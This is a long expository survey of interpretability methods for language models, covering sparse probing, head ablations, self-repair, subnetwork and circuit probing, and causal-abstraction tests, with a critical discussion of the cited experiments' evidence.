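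The probes selected between 1 and 35 neurons per 100,000. They classified new answers to trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for probes on the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, accuracy reached 97% in the largest Llama model. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 43%, worse than with random neurons.

For the intervention, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of these neurons by a factor between 0 and 3. A factor of 0 silences a neuron and 3 triples its activation. They then measured four behaviours:

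- accepting a false premise in a question
- following misleading information in the prompt
- abandoning a correct answer when the user objects
- complying with harmful requests

All four generally became more common as the factor rose. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, raising it from 0 (neurons silenced) to 3 (triple strength) increased the rates by roughly 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one result.

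The experiment doesn't establish this hypothesis. Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for detection but reported no such baseline for scaling, so it is hard to know how much any similar disturbance would have changed the four rates. Tripling an activation can also push the model outside its normal range. They use this to explain why some of the curves rise and then fall, as the tendency to give in to the user did in Gemma 3 4B. They also chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with the selected neurons silenced, so good trivia performance after silencing them is not independent evidence that the model can do without them for other purposes.

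Cavus and colleagues, who found that refitting the probes often selected different neurons, also repeated the intervention. Silencing nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing seven in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both changes were statistically significant, and they report that silencing random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce them. They take this to confirm that the neurons have a causal effect.

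However, if these neurons cause false answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy instead. Doubling their activations also lowered it, to 49.0% and 46.7%, as one would expect if any change to the neurons does a little harm. The original hypothesis could still be right, because the scoring counted refusals as wrong, and a less compliant model could have lost points by admitting ignorance more often. Separating refusals from false answers would help to decide between these explanations. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether the intervention damaged the model's other abilities, and they consider this the most important next step.

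It is also unclear whether the neurons track hallucination in general. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained the same kind of probe on six subjects in five models. The mean AUC was 0.783 when they tested a probe on the subject it was trained on and 0.563 on another subject, where 0.5 is chance. But several of their tasks, such as judging the sentiment of financial news or spotting vulnerable code, involve errors that few people would call hallucinations. Cavus and colleagues got AUCs between 0.626 and 0.868 when they trained a probe on one of three sets of factual questions and tested it on another. The probes may be detecting something common to failures of factual recall, which would be narrower than a general hallucination signal but still useful.

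### Choosing heads by their effects

The hallucination studies select neurons mainly because the neurons predict a label, then test what those neurons do. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) instead use interventions to make the selection. Their "symbolic probes" are carefully controlled prompts rather than trained classifiers.

Each prompt contains 200 symbols, a mixture of B and C, followed by 50 copies of A and a cue to answer with one of two words, such as "various" or "successful", neither of which is correct. Changing the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifts Pythia-410M's preference between the two words, measured by their logit difference. Li and colleagues called this shift the count effect, $\Delta$, and looked for a small group of the model's 384 attention heads that accounts for it.

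They scored each group in two ways. For removal, they set the heads' outputs to zero and measured the count effect that remained, $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$. For recovery, they replaced the heads' outputs on prompts with one count by their average outputs on prompts with the other, and measured the resulting shift, $\Gamma$:

$$\text{removal}=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|},\qquad \text{recovery}=1-\frac{|\Delta-\Gamma|}{|\Delta|}.$$

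Suppose the count effect is 2. If 0.5 remains after ablation, removal is 0.75. If patching shifts the preference by 1.6, recovery is 0.8, and a shift of 2.4 gets the same score because overshooting counts as an error. Li and colleagues patched from high counts to low and from low to high, and averaged the two results.

Using both scores guards against two mistakes. Ablation can abolish the effect just by disrupting the model, but disruption is unlikely to reproduce a shift of the right size. Patching can reproduce the shift using heads the model doesn't need, because other heads would maintain the effect without them. To find a group that scores well on both, Li and colleagues shortlisted heads by their direct contribution to the logit difference and tested each one individually. They then built the group one head at a time, up to 12, each time adding the head that most improved the average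 of the two scores.

| Order of the symbols | Heads selected | Removal | Recovery | Removal with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.020 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.043 |
| Alternating, then the excess | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.061 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.069 |

The selected heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect, far more than random heads from the same layers. The result for the single head in the first row is less impressive because the count effect there was only 0.24 logits, compared with 3.18 when the order was random. On pairs of counts that Li and colleagues hadn't used to select them, the groups still removed 61% to 84% of the effect on average.

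"Counting" describes these heads only loosely, because they evidently respond to the symbols' positions as well as their number. Rearranging the symbols without changing how many of each there were shifted the preference by 0.32 to 1.85 logits, and ablating the selected heads also removed 60% to 84% of those shifts.

Li and colleagues then tried a task in ordinary English. The model reads sixteen reports about, say, whether an item is open or closed, and answers whether more reports support one state than the other. Some reports are negative ("the item is not closed"), so the model can't succeed by counting the words "open" and "closed". Ablating eight heads selected using only symbolic prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered average accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random groups with the same number of heads in each layer lowered it by 0.8 points.

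This is better evidence than a high score on the symbolic prompts, because no English text went into choosing the heads. But it doesn't show which part of the task the heads perform. The answers to both sets of prompts are "yes" or "no", so the heads might help choose between those words at the end rather than compare the evidence.

### When the model doesn't use the information

Interventions like these are the main response to the old objection that a probe may find information the model never uses. A related worry is that the probe itself has learned the task, so its success is only weak evidence about the model.

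*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to address the worry that a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. For a part-of-speech probe, the researcher replaces the real labels with random ones, giving every occurrence of a word the same label. "Key" might always be class 1 and "cabinet" class 2. Because the classes are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising which word belongs to which. Hewitt and Liang recommend subtracting the control-task score from the real-task score, and call the difference selectivity. Cavus and colleagues note that probes can do very well on the random labels.

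A probe that reads one neuron has little room to memorise, which Gurnee and colleagues count as an advantage of sparsity. This does not imply that the probe is a more reliable sign of what the model uses, though they hope it is. A model could contain a neuron that detects plurals perfectly but whose output no later component reads. A probe on that neuron would be simple and have high selectivity, but ablating the neuron would not change the model's behaviour.

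Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a test of use in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). The researcher trains a linear probe for a concept and removes the direction it relies on from every activation vector:

$$x' = x-\frac{w^\top x}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

Here $w$ is the probe's weight vector. After this step the same probe can't distinguish the classes, but a new one might, so she trains another on the altered vectors and removes its direction too. She repeats this until linear probes do no better than guessing, then runs the rest of the model on the resulting vectors. If the model's predictions worsen more than when she removes the same number of random directions, the model was probably using the concept. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the concept would affect the model's predictions, which strongly supports the original objection.

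Hao and Linzen reversed the information about subject number in BERT. Reversing information tests a more specific prediction than deleting it, because a model that uses the information should then choose the wrong verb form rather than just perform worse.

Amnesic probing removes only what a linear probe can detect, and the directions it removes may also carry other information that is correlated with the concept in the data. It gave misleading results in an arithmetic test.

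Erasure also tests the whole layer, whereas ablating a few neurons tests the probe's choice of components, so the two are useful together. If erasing subject number from a layer makes a model choose the wrong verbs but ablating the selected neurons does not, the layer matters, and the probe has either picked the wrong neurons or missed some that carry the same information. If the erasure has no effect but the ablation hurts the model's performance, the neurons are probably doing something besides representing number.

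### Zeroing the wrong numbers

All of this assumes that the researcher ablated the component she meant to ablate. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that this assumption was false for a program meant to switch off individual attention heads in GPT-2 small.

Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers, which the model joins into a list of 768. It then multiplies this list by a matrix, the output projection, before adding the result to the residual stream. If $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $W_h$ the part of the matrix that applies to it, the layer's attention output is

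$$z_1W_1+z_2W_2+\dots+z_{12}W_{12}.$$

Each term is a vector of 768 numbers. To ablate the first head, the program should set $z_1$ to zero before the multiplication, which removes the first term. The faulty program instead set the first 64 numbers of the sum to zero after the multiplication. Every head contributes to those 64 numbers, and the first head also contributes to the other 704.

For example, if one head adds $(4, 1)$ and a second adds $(-3, 2)$, the total is $(1, 3)$. Removing the first head should leave $(-3, 2)$. Setting the first number of the total to zero instead leaves $(0, 3)$, which keeps part of the first head's contribution and discards part of the second's.

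Huang compared the two procedures on a copying task, in which the model sees four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The effects they measured across all 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. The mistake is easy to make because the output of the attention layer is the natural place to attach the code. It is also hard to notice, because the faulty version does change the model's predictions. Huang's remedy is a short automatic check that, before the projection, only the chosen head's 64 numbers have changed.

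The choice of measure can also hide an ablation's effects. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0% of a set of simple additions. Accuracy on the additions can't fall any further, and on the copying task an ablation can make the correct answer much less probable without changing the model's top choice. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can fall in both cases.

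### Random heads and new examples

With the corrected ablation, Huang ranked all 144 heads on 100 copying examples and tested the top five on another 100. The second set is necessary because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. The ranking was nearly the same on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

On the new examples, ablating one of the five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. For 1,000 random groups of five heads, the mean drop was 0.029, and 90% of the groups fell between −0.033 and 0.113. Three of the selected heads were in the first layer and one was in the second, and ablating heads that early can affect all the later layers. Huang therefore also drew 1,000 random groups with the same number of heads from each layer. Their mean drop was higher, at 0.051, but no group in either comparison had as large an effect as the selected five.

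So these heads matter for copying, but the evidence that they are specific to copying was much weaker. Ablating them also reduced performance on the additions by about 0.27, though that task has little to do with copying. The effect on copying was only 0.139 larger, and about 8% of random groups showed a difference at least as large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 and 27% of random groups matched it. On DistilGPT2 the heads did seem specific to copying, so the result depends on the model.

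The hallucination experiments need the same comparison. If silencing the selected neurons also lowered accuracy on questions the model rarely gets wrong, calling them hallucination neurons would be misleading, even if they reliably outperformed random neurons.

### Self-repair

Even a correct ablation with good controls can underestimate a component's effect, because other components may compensate for its loss. Researchers usually explain this self-repair as backup components taking over. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that many of the compensating components were already active and counteracting the ablated component.

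They studied how four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge statements as true or false. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons responsible for slightly more than half of the gap between the logits for the right and wrong verdicts. Instead of simply deleting the core neurons' signal, they varied it by a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ a core neuron has its normal activation, at $-1$ it has the activation from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each later neuron supported the correct verdict and found that a straight line usually fitted well:

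$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

A neuron with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. Suppose the core directly adds 4 to the gap, and a counterweight has $\text{own}_r=0$ and $\gamma_r=-1$. In the normal model the counterweight subtracts 1, leaving a gap of 3. Ablating the core by setting $\lambda=0$ removes both contributions, so the gap falls by 3, although the core was directly contributing 4. The gap falls by less than 4 because the counterweight no longer subtracts 1, but it looks as if something has made up for a quarter of the loss.

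Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and similar units. Of these, 52 were reliably counterweights and 16 reinforced the core. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of the range. A backup that stayed inactive until the core failed would have produced a bend instead of a straight line, so this is good evidence against a sudden switch in these models. The proportions may be quite different elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood. They also found counterweights among the attention heads in a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern.

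Counterweights are a particular problem for sparse probing because they respond to the signal from the core, so they can predict the label as well as the neurons that produce the behaviour. Probing cannot distinguish the two, but ablating a counterweight would strengthen the behaviour, so the researcher has to check the direction of the effect as well as its size.

True backups pose a different problem. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that removing redundant components together can reveal an importance that removing them one at a time hides. Li and colleagues' joint search partly solves this, because the value it assigns to each head depends on the heads already in the group. But it adds one head at a time, so it can still miss a pair of backups if neither improves the score alone.

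## What changes when the probe is a mask over the model's own weights?

The sparse probes described so far train a small classifier on the activations of an unchanged model. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, proposed removing parts of the model instead. They freeze the weights and search for a mask that sets some of them to zero, leaving a subnetwork that performs a task such as labelling each word's part of speech.

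Cao and colleagues wanted a probe that could find complicated patterns but couldn't easily learn the task by itself. A linear probe misses nonlinear patterns, while an MLP probe can learn a good deal about parts of speech on its own. A mask can only keep or remove the model's existing weights.

Masking weights can also separate signals that a sparse probe has to take together. Suppose a neuron adds up a signal for plural nouns and a signal for the past tense. A sparse probe can only use or ignore the sum, but a mask can switch off the weight that brings in the tense signal, so that the neuron tracks only plural nouns. But in the full model the neuron still combines both signals, so a successful mask shows what the model's weights can be made to compute, which may differ from what they normally compute.

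### Learning which weights to keep

A model with $d$ weights has $2^d$ possible masks, and gradient descent can't adjust a switch that is either on or off. Cao and colleagues therefore used a soft switch, the "hard concrete" distribution, from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017). Each weight $\phi_i$ gets a trainable score $\theta_i$. At every training step, the program draws a random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1 and computes the switch $Z_i$:

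$$S_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left(\log\frac{U_i}{1-U_i}+\theta_i\right)\right),\qquad Z_i=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,S_i-0.1)\big).$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the temperature $t$ controls how close the results are to those ends. Stretching $S_i$ to the range −0.1 to 1.1 and then clipping it to between 0 and 1 makes many switches exactly 0 or 1. With $\theta_i=0$ and $t=0.5$, drawing $U_i=0.1$ gives a switch of 0, drawing 0.5 gives 0.5, and drawing 0.9 gives 1. About 23% of draws give exactly 0 and another 23% exactly 1. Raising $\theta_i$ makes 1 more likely, so gradient descent can gradually turn a weight on or off by changing its score.

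The training objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{E}_U\big[L\big(f(x;\phi * Z),\,y\big)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}P(Z_i\neq 0).$$

The first term is the average loss of the masked model $f$ on the labelled examples $D$. The second is an L0 penalty, which grows with the expected share of weights that stay on. Unlike L1 regularisation, it doesn't shrink the surviving weights, because every nonzero weight adds the same amount to the penalty, whatever its size. Cao and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half, and then held it fixed, so training first fitted the mask to the task and only later made it sparse.

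After training, each switch needs a fixed value instead of a random draw. Louizos and colleagues compute each switch from its score alone, which can still leave some switches partly on. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), a later study that uses subnetwork probing, rounds every switch to 0 or 1 with a threshold.

Training adjusts the mask together with the weights of a classification head, which takes the masked model's final vectors as input. For parts of speech and named entities (names of people, places and organisations), the head is a linear probe. For dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it grammatically depends on, Cao and colleagues used a more complex head that scores pairs of words.

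### Testing the probe on random models

Choosing which weights to keep is a form of learning. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024), a mask over random weights was enough to recognise 92% of handwritten digits. A subnetwork that performs a task is therefore evidence about the model only if the same search does much worse on an untrained model.

Cao and colleagues ran this check on BERT. They compared the original model with two copies. In one, they reset the layers to random values ("reset encoder"), and in the other, they also reset the word vectors ("reset all"). A good probe should score high on the original and low on the copies. They masked whole neurons and used a probe with one hidden layer as the MLP baseline.

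| Task | Probe | Pre-trained | Reset encoder | Reset all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech | MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Dependency parsing | MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Named entities | MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The subnetwork probe scored higher than the MLP on the original BERT in all three tasks. The claim that it is less able to learn a task by itself has weaker support. On parts of speech, it did slightly better than the MLP on both random models, and on dependency parsing the two were almost level when the encoder was reset but the word vectors were kept. The only large difference that supports this claim is on named entities in the fully reset model. Still, the gap between the original and the reset encoder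 was wider for the subnetwork probe on every task, by 10 points on dependency parsing. The high part-of-speech scores with a reset encoder are not surprising, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech and the word vectors still identify the word.

Cao and colleagues also compared the probes at equal complexity, measured as the number of bits needed to write down a probe's parameters. Each switch in the subnetwork probe takes one bit, and they varied the total by making one switch control a single weight, a neuron, or a whole weight matrix. For the MLP probe, they limited the rank of the hidden layer and assumed first 1 and then 32 bits per parameter, because the right precision is debatable. The subnetwork probe was more accurate at any given complexity, even with the MLP at one bit per parameter. On part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing, it did well with just 72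 bits, one for each weight matrix by their count, whereas the MLP's accuracy had already fallen sharply at about 20,000 bits. These counts leave out the classification head. The comparison is still fair because both probes train one, but turning BERT into a part-of-speech tagger takes far more than 72 bits in total.

In the original BERT, the surviving weights for parts of speech tended to be in earlier layers than those for dependencies, which tended to come before those for named entities. In the reset encoder, they were spread evenly over the layers. This fits an earlier finding, from classifiers trained on each layer, that BERT handles simpler linguistic tasks in its earlier layers. Too strong a penalty can make the comparison between the two models misleading. At the highest setting, the named-entity score fell to 50.7 on the original model, below the 57.6 on the reset encoder, so a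 researcher who tried only that setting would have concluded that training had taught BERT nothing about named entities.

None of this shows that BERT uses parts of speech when it fills in a hidden word. The subnetwork performs a different task from the one BERT was trained for, and Cao and colleagues didn't test how removing it affects BERT's own predictions. Later work adapted such masks to find circuits by applying them to components or the connections between them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) lists this approach as one of the main families of circuit search.

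### Circuit probing

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) added the missing ablation. Its method, circuit probing, searches one attention or MLP block at a time for neurons that compute a hypothesised intermediate variable. If the block computes whether the subject is singular or plural, some of its neurons should write similar vectors to the residual stream for all plural subjects and different ones for singular subjects. The researcher labels each input with the value of the variable and uses the labels to train a mask, rather than a classifier, that makes the block's output vectors cluster by label.

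Let $v_i$ be the masked block's output for example $i$ in a batch of $b$ examples. The objective combines a soft nearest-neighbours loss with an L0 penalty:

$$\min_m\; -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{\cos(v_i,v_j)}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\cos(v_i,v_k)}}+\lambda\sum_n m_n.$$

Here $\cos(v_i,v_j)$ is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The fraction is the share of an example's total similarity to the others that comes from examples with the same label. In a batch of "the keys", "the books" and "the key", the fraction for "the keys" is $1/(1+1)=0.5$ if all three vectors are at right angles to each other. If a better mask makes the two plural vectors point the same way and the singular one the opposite way, the fraction rises to $e/(e+e^{-1})\approx 0.88$.

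For the mask, Lepori and colleagues used continuous sparsification, which Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019) developed for shrinking networks in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*. Each neuron has a score $s$ that determines its switch, $m=\sigma(\beta s)$, without random draws, and training gradually raises $\beta$. Lepori and colleagues started every score at 0, so every switch began at 0.5, and raised $\beta$ to 200. As $\beta$ rises from 1 to 200, the switch for a neuron with a score of 0.05 goes from 0.51 to 0.99995, and the switch for one with a score of −0.05 goes from 0.49 to almost 0. At the end, the mask keeps every neuron with a positive score and removes the rest.

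Savarese and colleagues preferred this to random switches because the network's output for a given input doesn't vary between random draws, and because the final mask behaves much like the one used in training. They trained the network's weights along with the mask, whereas circuit probing freezes the weights because it is meant to examine the existing model.

Lepori and colleagues then test the circuit in two ways. First, they pick one random training example for each value of the variable, record the circuit's output vector for each, and give every new example the label of the closest recorded vector. This test is deliberately strict, because one example per class leaves little room for a classifier to make up for a poor circuit. Second, they invert the mask, which switches off the circuit and leaves everything else on, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

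### Two routes to the same answer

Three of the four experiments used small models trained on arithmetic tasks, whose plausible algorithms can all be listed. In the first, a one-layer transformer learned to compute $a^2-b^2$ modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113). Since $a^2-b^2=(a+b)(a-b)$, the model could square both numbers and subtract, or it could multiply their sum by their difference. The two algorithms have different intermediate variables.

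Circuit probing on the attention block decoded $a^2$ and $-b^2$ with 99% accuracy, but $a+b$ and $a-b$ with only 1%. Linear and nonlinear probes gave almost identical results. For $a+b$ and $a-b$, the L0 penalty removed every neuron, leaving an empty circuit. Ablating the circuit for $a^2$ or $-b^2$ cut the model's accuracy from 100% to below 1%.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because each of the two circuits contained about 53% of the parameters. Removing more than half of the only attention block would probably ruin the model regardless of what those parameters did, and too few parameters remain outside each circuit to form a control of the same size. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes circuit probing as a search for the sparsest possible subnetwork that computes the variable, but training isn't guaranteed to find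 that subnetwork.

A test without a mask gives better evidence that the model had been squaring the numbers. When Lepori and colleagues retrained it to compute $a^2$, it learned faster than a new model, and when they retrained it to compute $a+b$, it learned more slowly.

### The causal-abstraction baseline

Lepori and colleagues also compared circuit probing with a method that tests a complete hypothesised algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first decides what the model computes and then looks for where. The method's central operation is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that checks for a specific new answer. Suppose the model receives $a=3$ and $b=2$, for which the answer is $9-4=5$. The researcher replaces the part of the activations thought to hold $a^2$ with the same part from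 a run with $a=5$. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer $25-4=21$. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model's answer matches the hypothesised algorithm's.

The variable needn't sit in particular neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activation vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. The researcher had to guess how many coordinates to swap. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this guess with "boundless" distributed alignment search, which learns boundaries $b_1<b_2<\dots$ between the coordinates that belong to different variables. The mask for variable $j$ at coordinate $k$ is

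$$(M_j)_k=\sigma\!\left(\frac{k-b_j}{t}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1}-k}{t}\right),$$

which is close to 1 between the two boundaries and close to 0 elsewhere. Lowering $t$ during training sharpens the edges.

Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of determining whether a price lies between two bounds. They tested four algorithms. One checks the price against the lower bound, and another checks it against each bound separately. For both, interchange accuracy reached or exceeded 0.85, the model's own accuracy on the task. The third uses the distance from the midpoint and the fourth treats the bounds as a single interval. These two peaked at around 0.72. Random rotations scored about 0.60 for them and 0.50 for the first two, so the comparison clearly favours separate checks against the bounds.

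On the $a^2-b^2$ model, boundless alignment search agreed with circuit probing, with interchange accuracy of 98% for $a^2$, 99% for $-b^2$, and 1% for each of the alternatives. I give this more weight than the ablations, since breaking a model is much easier than making it produce a particular new answer. Circuit probing can't run this test, which replaces one variable and leaves the others alone, because nobody knows how several circuits in one block combine into a single output vector, as Lepori and colleagues acknowledge. But circuit probing has the advantage of needing only one hypothesised variable. Boundless alignment search needs a full account of how the variables produce the answer, which is possible for a narrow task like comparing prices but not for predicting ordinary text.

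### Shared and separate variables

The second experiment tested whether a model reuses a computation that two tasks share. The input contains three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a token that selects the task. Task 1 depends on $a$ modulo 29 and $b$ modulo 31, while Task 2 depends on $a$ modulo 29 and $c$ modulo 23. The remainder of $a$ is therefore a shared variable, and each task has its own "free" variable.

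Circuit probing and linear probes both found the two variables relevant to each task and not the irrelevant one. A nonlinear probe also decoded the irrelevant one, an example of a powerful probe computing something that the model doesn't. Lepori and colleagues then ablated the circuits and, for comparison, erased the same variables from the residual stream with amnesic probing. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on each task after these interventions.

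| Variable removed | Task 1, ablated | Task 2, ablated | Task 1, erased | Task 2, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (found on Task 1) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Shared (found on Task 2) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Task 1's free variable | 3.2 | 28.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Task 2's free variable | 48 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

Ablating the circuit for the shared variable ruined both tasks. Ablating the circuit for a free variable ruined its own task and did less damage to the other, whereas erasure ruined both tasks every time. The uneven damage makes the circuit ablations better evidence than the ablations in the first experiment, because breaking the attention block would have damaged both tasks equally.

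The separation is only partial, however. An accuracy of 28.1% on Task 2 still means most answers were wrong. The two free-variable circuits also overlapped almost completely in the attention block's output matrix, so Lepori and colleagues restricted the ablation to the matrix that prepares the inputs to the heads, where the circuits were mostly distinct. Making this choice after inspecting the overlap made them more likely to find a separation. Within that block, Task 1's free variable was mainly in one head and Task 2's in another, but both circuits extended into other heads, so ablating whole heads would have missed part of each circuit.

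### Watching a circuit form

Small models sometimes memorise their training examples and only much later learn to answer new ones, a phenomenon called grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a model that does modular addition and found that the change is less sudden than it looks, because the general algorithm forms gradually while the model still relies on memorisation. The memorised answers disappear afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers usually derive measures of such progress from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

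Lepori and colleagues wanted to observe the same process without first working out the whole algorithm. They trained a model on $a^2+b$ modulo 113, using a third of all possible inputs. Its accuracy on the other inputs rose slowly until about epoch 10,000 and was nearly perfect by epoch 17,500, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Circuit probing for $a^2$ improved steadily and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, so the circuit was largely in place before the model did well on the inputs it hadn't been trained on. Linear and nonlinear probes, however, decoded $a^2$ almost perfectly from very early in training.

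To find out which method to believe, Lepori and colleagues also probed for $b^2$, which the task never requires. Both ordinary probes decoded it with 100% accuracy, while circuit probing scored 54.9%. A block that only identifies $b$ would still score about 50% on this test, because almost every number shares its square modulo 113 with one other number. For example, 2 and 111 have the same square. If the recorded example for that square has $b = 2$, a circuit that identifies $b$ without squaring it will match new inputs where $b = 2$ but not those where $b = 111$.

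A trained probe can do better because it can learn to group 2 with 111. The model's vectors have 128 entries and there are only 113 numbers, so a linear probe can sort the numbers into almost any groups, much as it can memorise random labels in a control task. The probe's perfect score depends on both the model's representation of $b$ and what the probe itself learned about squares in training.

### Why erasure gives the wrong answer

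Amnesic probing didn't expose this. Erasing a variable that the model doesn't use should leave its accuracy unchanged, but erasing $b^2$ lowered accuracy on new inputs throughout training, though less so by the end. Erasing $a^2$ brought that accuracy close to zero even early on, before the circuit had formed.

The accuracy falls because linearly erasing $b^2$ also removes most of what distinguishes one value of $b$ from another, and the model needs $b$ to compute $a^2+b$. Lepori and colleagues used a method from *LEACE* (2023), which removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the vectors as little as possible. *LEACE* proves that a linear probe can do no better than constant guessing exactly when every class has the same average vector. To erase $b^2$, the method must therefore make the average vector for the pair 2 and 111 equal to the average for 3 and 110, and so on for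 every pair.

Erasing a concept can remove more directions when the concept has more possible values. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this method removes at most one direction for a concept with two values, such as singular and plural. There are 57 different squares modulo 113, so erasing $b^2$ can remove up to 56 of the model's 128 directions. In the first experiment, erasing $a+b$ lowered accuracy to 35.3%, even though linear probes couldn't decode $a+b$ at all. Since $a+b$ has 113 possible values, that edit could remove up to 112 directions, so small chance differences between the class averages may have been enough to do serious damage.

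Elazar and colleagues got a similar result with BERT. To erase 41 types of grammatical dependency, they removed 738 of its 768 directions, and its accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12.3%, so most of the drop would have occurred even without targeting grammar.

The ablation step of circuit probing failed in the same way. Ablating the circuit that the search returned for $b^2$ destroyed the model's performance, just as ablating the circuit for $a^2$ did. Lepori and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because the nearest-neighbour test had already shown that the $b^2$ circuit didn't compute $b^2$. That defence is reasonable, but it means that the ablation didn't help distinguish the used variable from the unused one. The nearest-neighbour test distinguished them, and boundless alignment search confirmed the result by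 showing that $a^2$ became more important over training while $b^2$ never mattered.

Some newer methods build the ablation into the search. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes one that learns masks over weights and connections together, with an extra loss term that pushes the model towards random predictions when the circuit is switched off. This should help the circuit include everything the model relies on. But because the masks are trained to make the remaining model fail, that failure isn't independent evidence that the circuit is the right one.

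### Agreement in GPT-2

In the last experiment, Lepori and colleagues returned to the choice between "is" and "are", using GPT-2 small, which was trained on ordinary text. They gave the model the beginnings of sentences with one distracting noun, such as "the authors behind the assistants", and searched every block for a circuit that computes whether the subject is singular or plural. They did the same for reflexive pronouns, where "the consultants that the parents loved doubted" should be followed by "themselves" rather than "herself" or "himself".

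For both kinds of agreement, the most damaging circuit to ablate was in the attention block of layer 6, counting from 0. Without it, the model was much worse at choosing the right form, both on sentences like those used in the search and on sentences with two distracting nouns. Lepori and colleagues also ablated five random sets of neurons from outside the circuit, each the same size as the circuit, and found no harm. The random sets may have contributed less to the block's output, so this control doesn't rule out every kind of general disruption. But the model's other predictions also stayed sensible, as expected if the ablation disrupted its tracking of the subject but not the rest of its English. After "The book from the executives", the 15 most likely next tokens originally included "was" and "is". With the circuit ablated, "were" and "are" replaced these, while words such as "of", "at"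 and "who" remained.

Lepori and colleagues also searched for a circuit that detects the number of the noun directly before the verb, whether or not that noun is the subject. They found one in the first MLP block, and ablating it reduced subject-verb agreement almost to chance. This suggests that GPT-2 computes whether each noun is singular or plural in the first block, and that attention in layer 6 later moves the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Linear probes couldn't have revealed this sequence, because they decoded number from early on and at almost every later layer.

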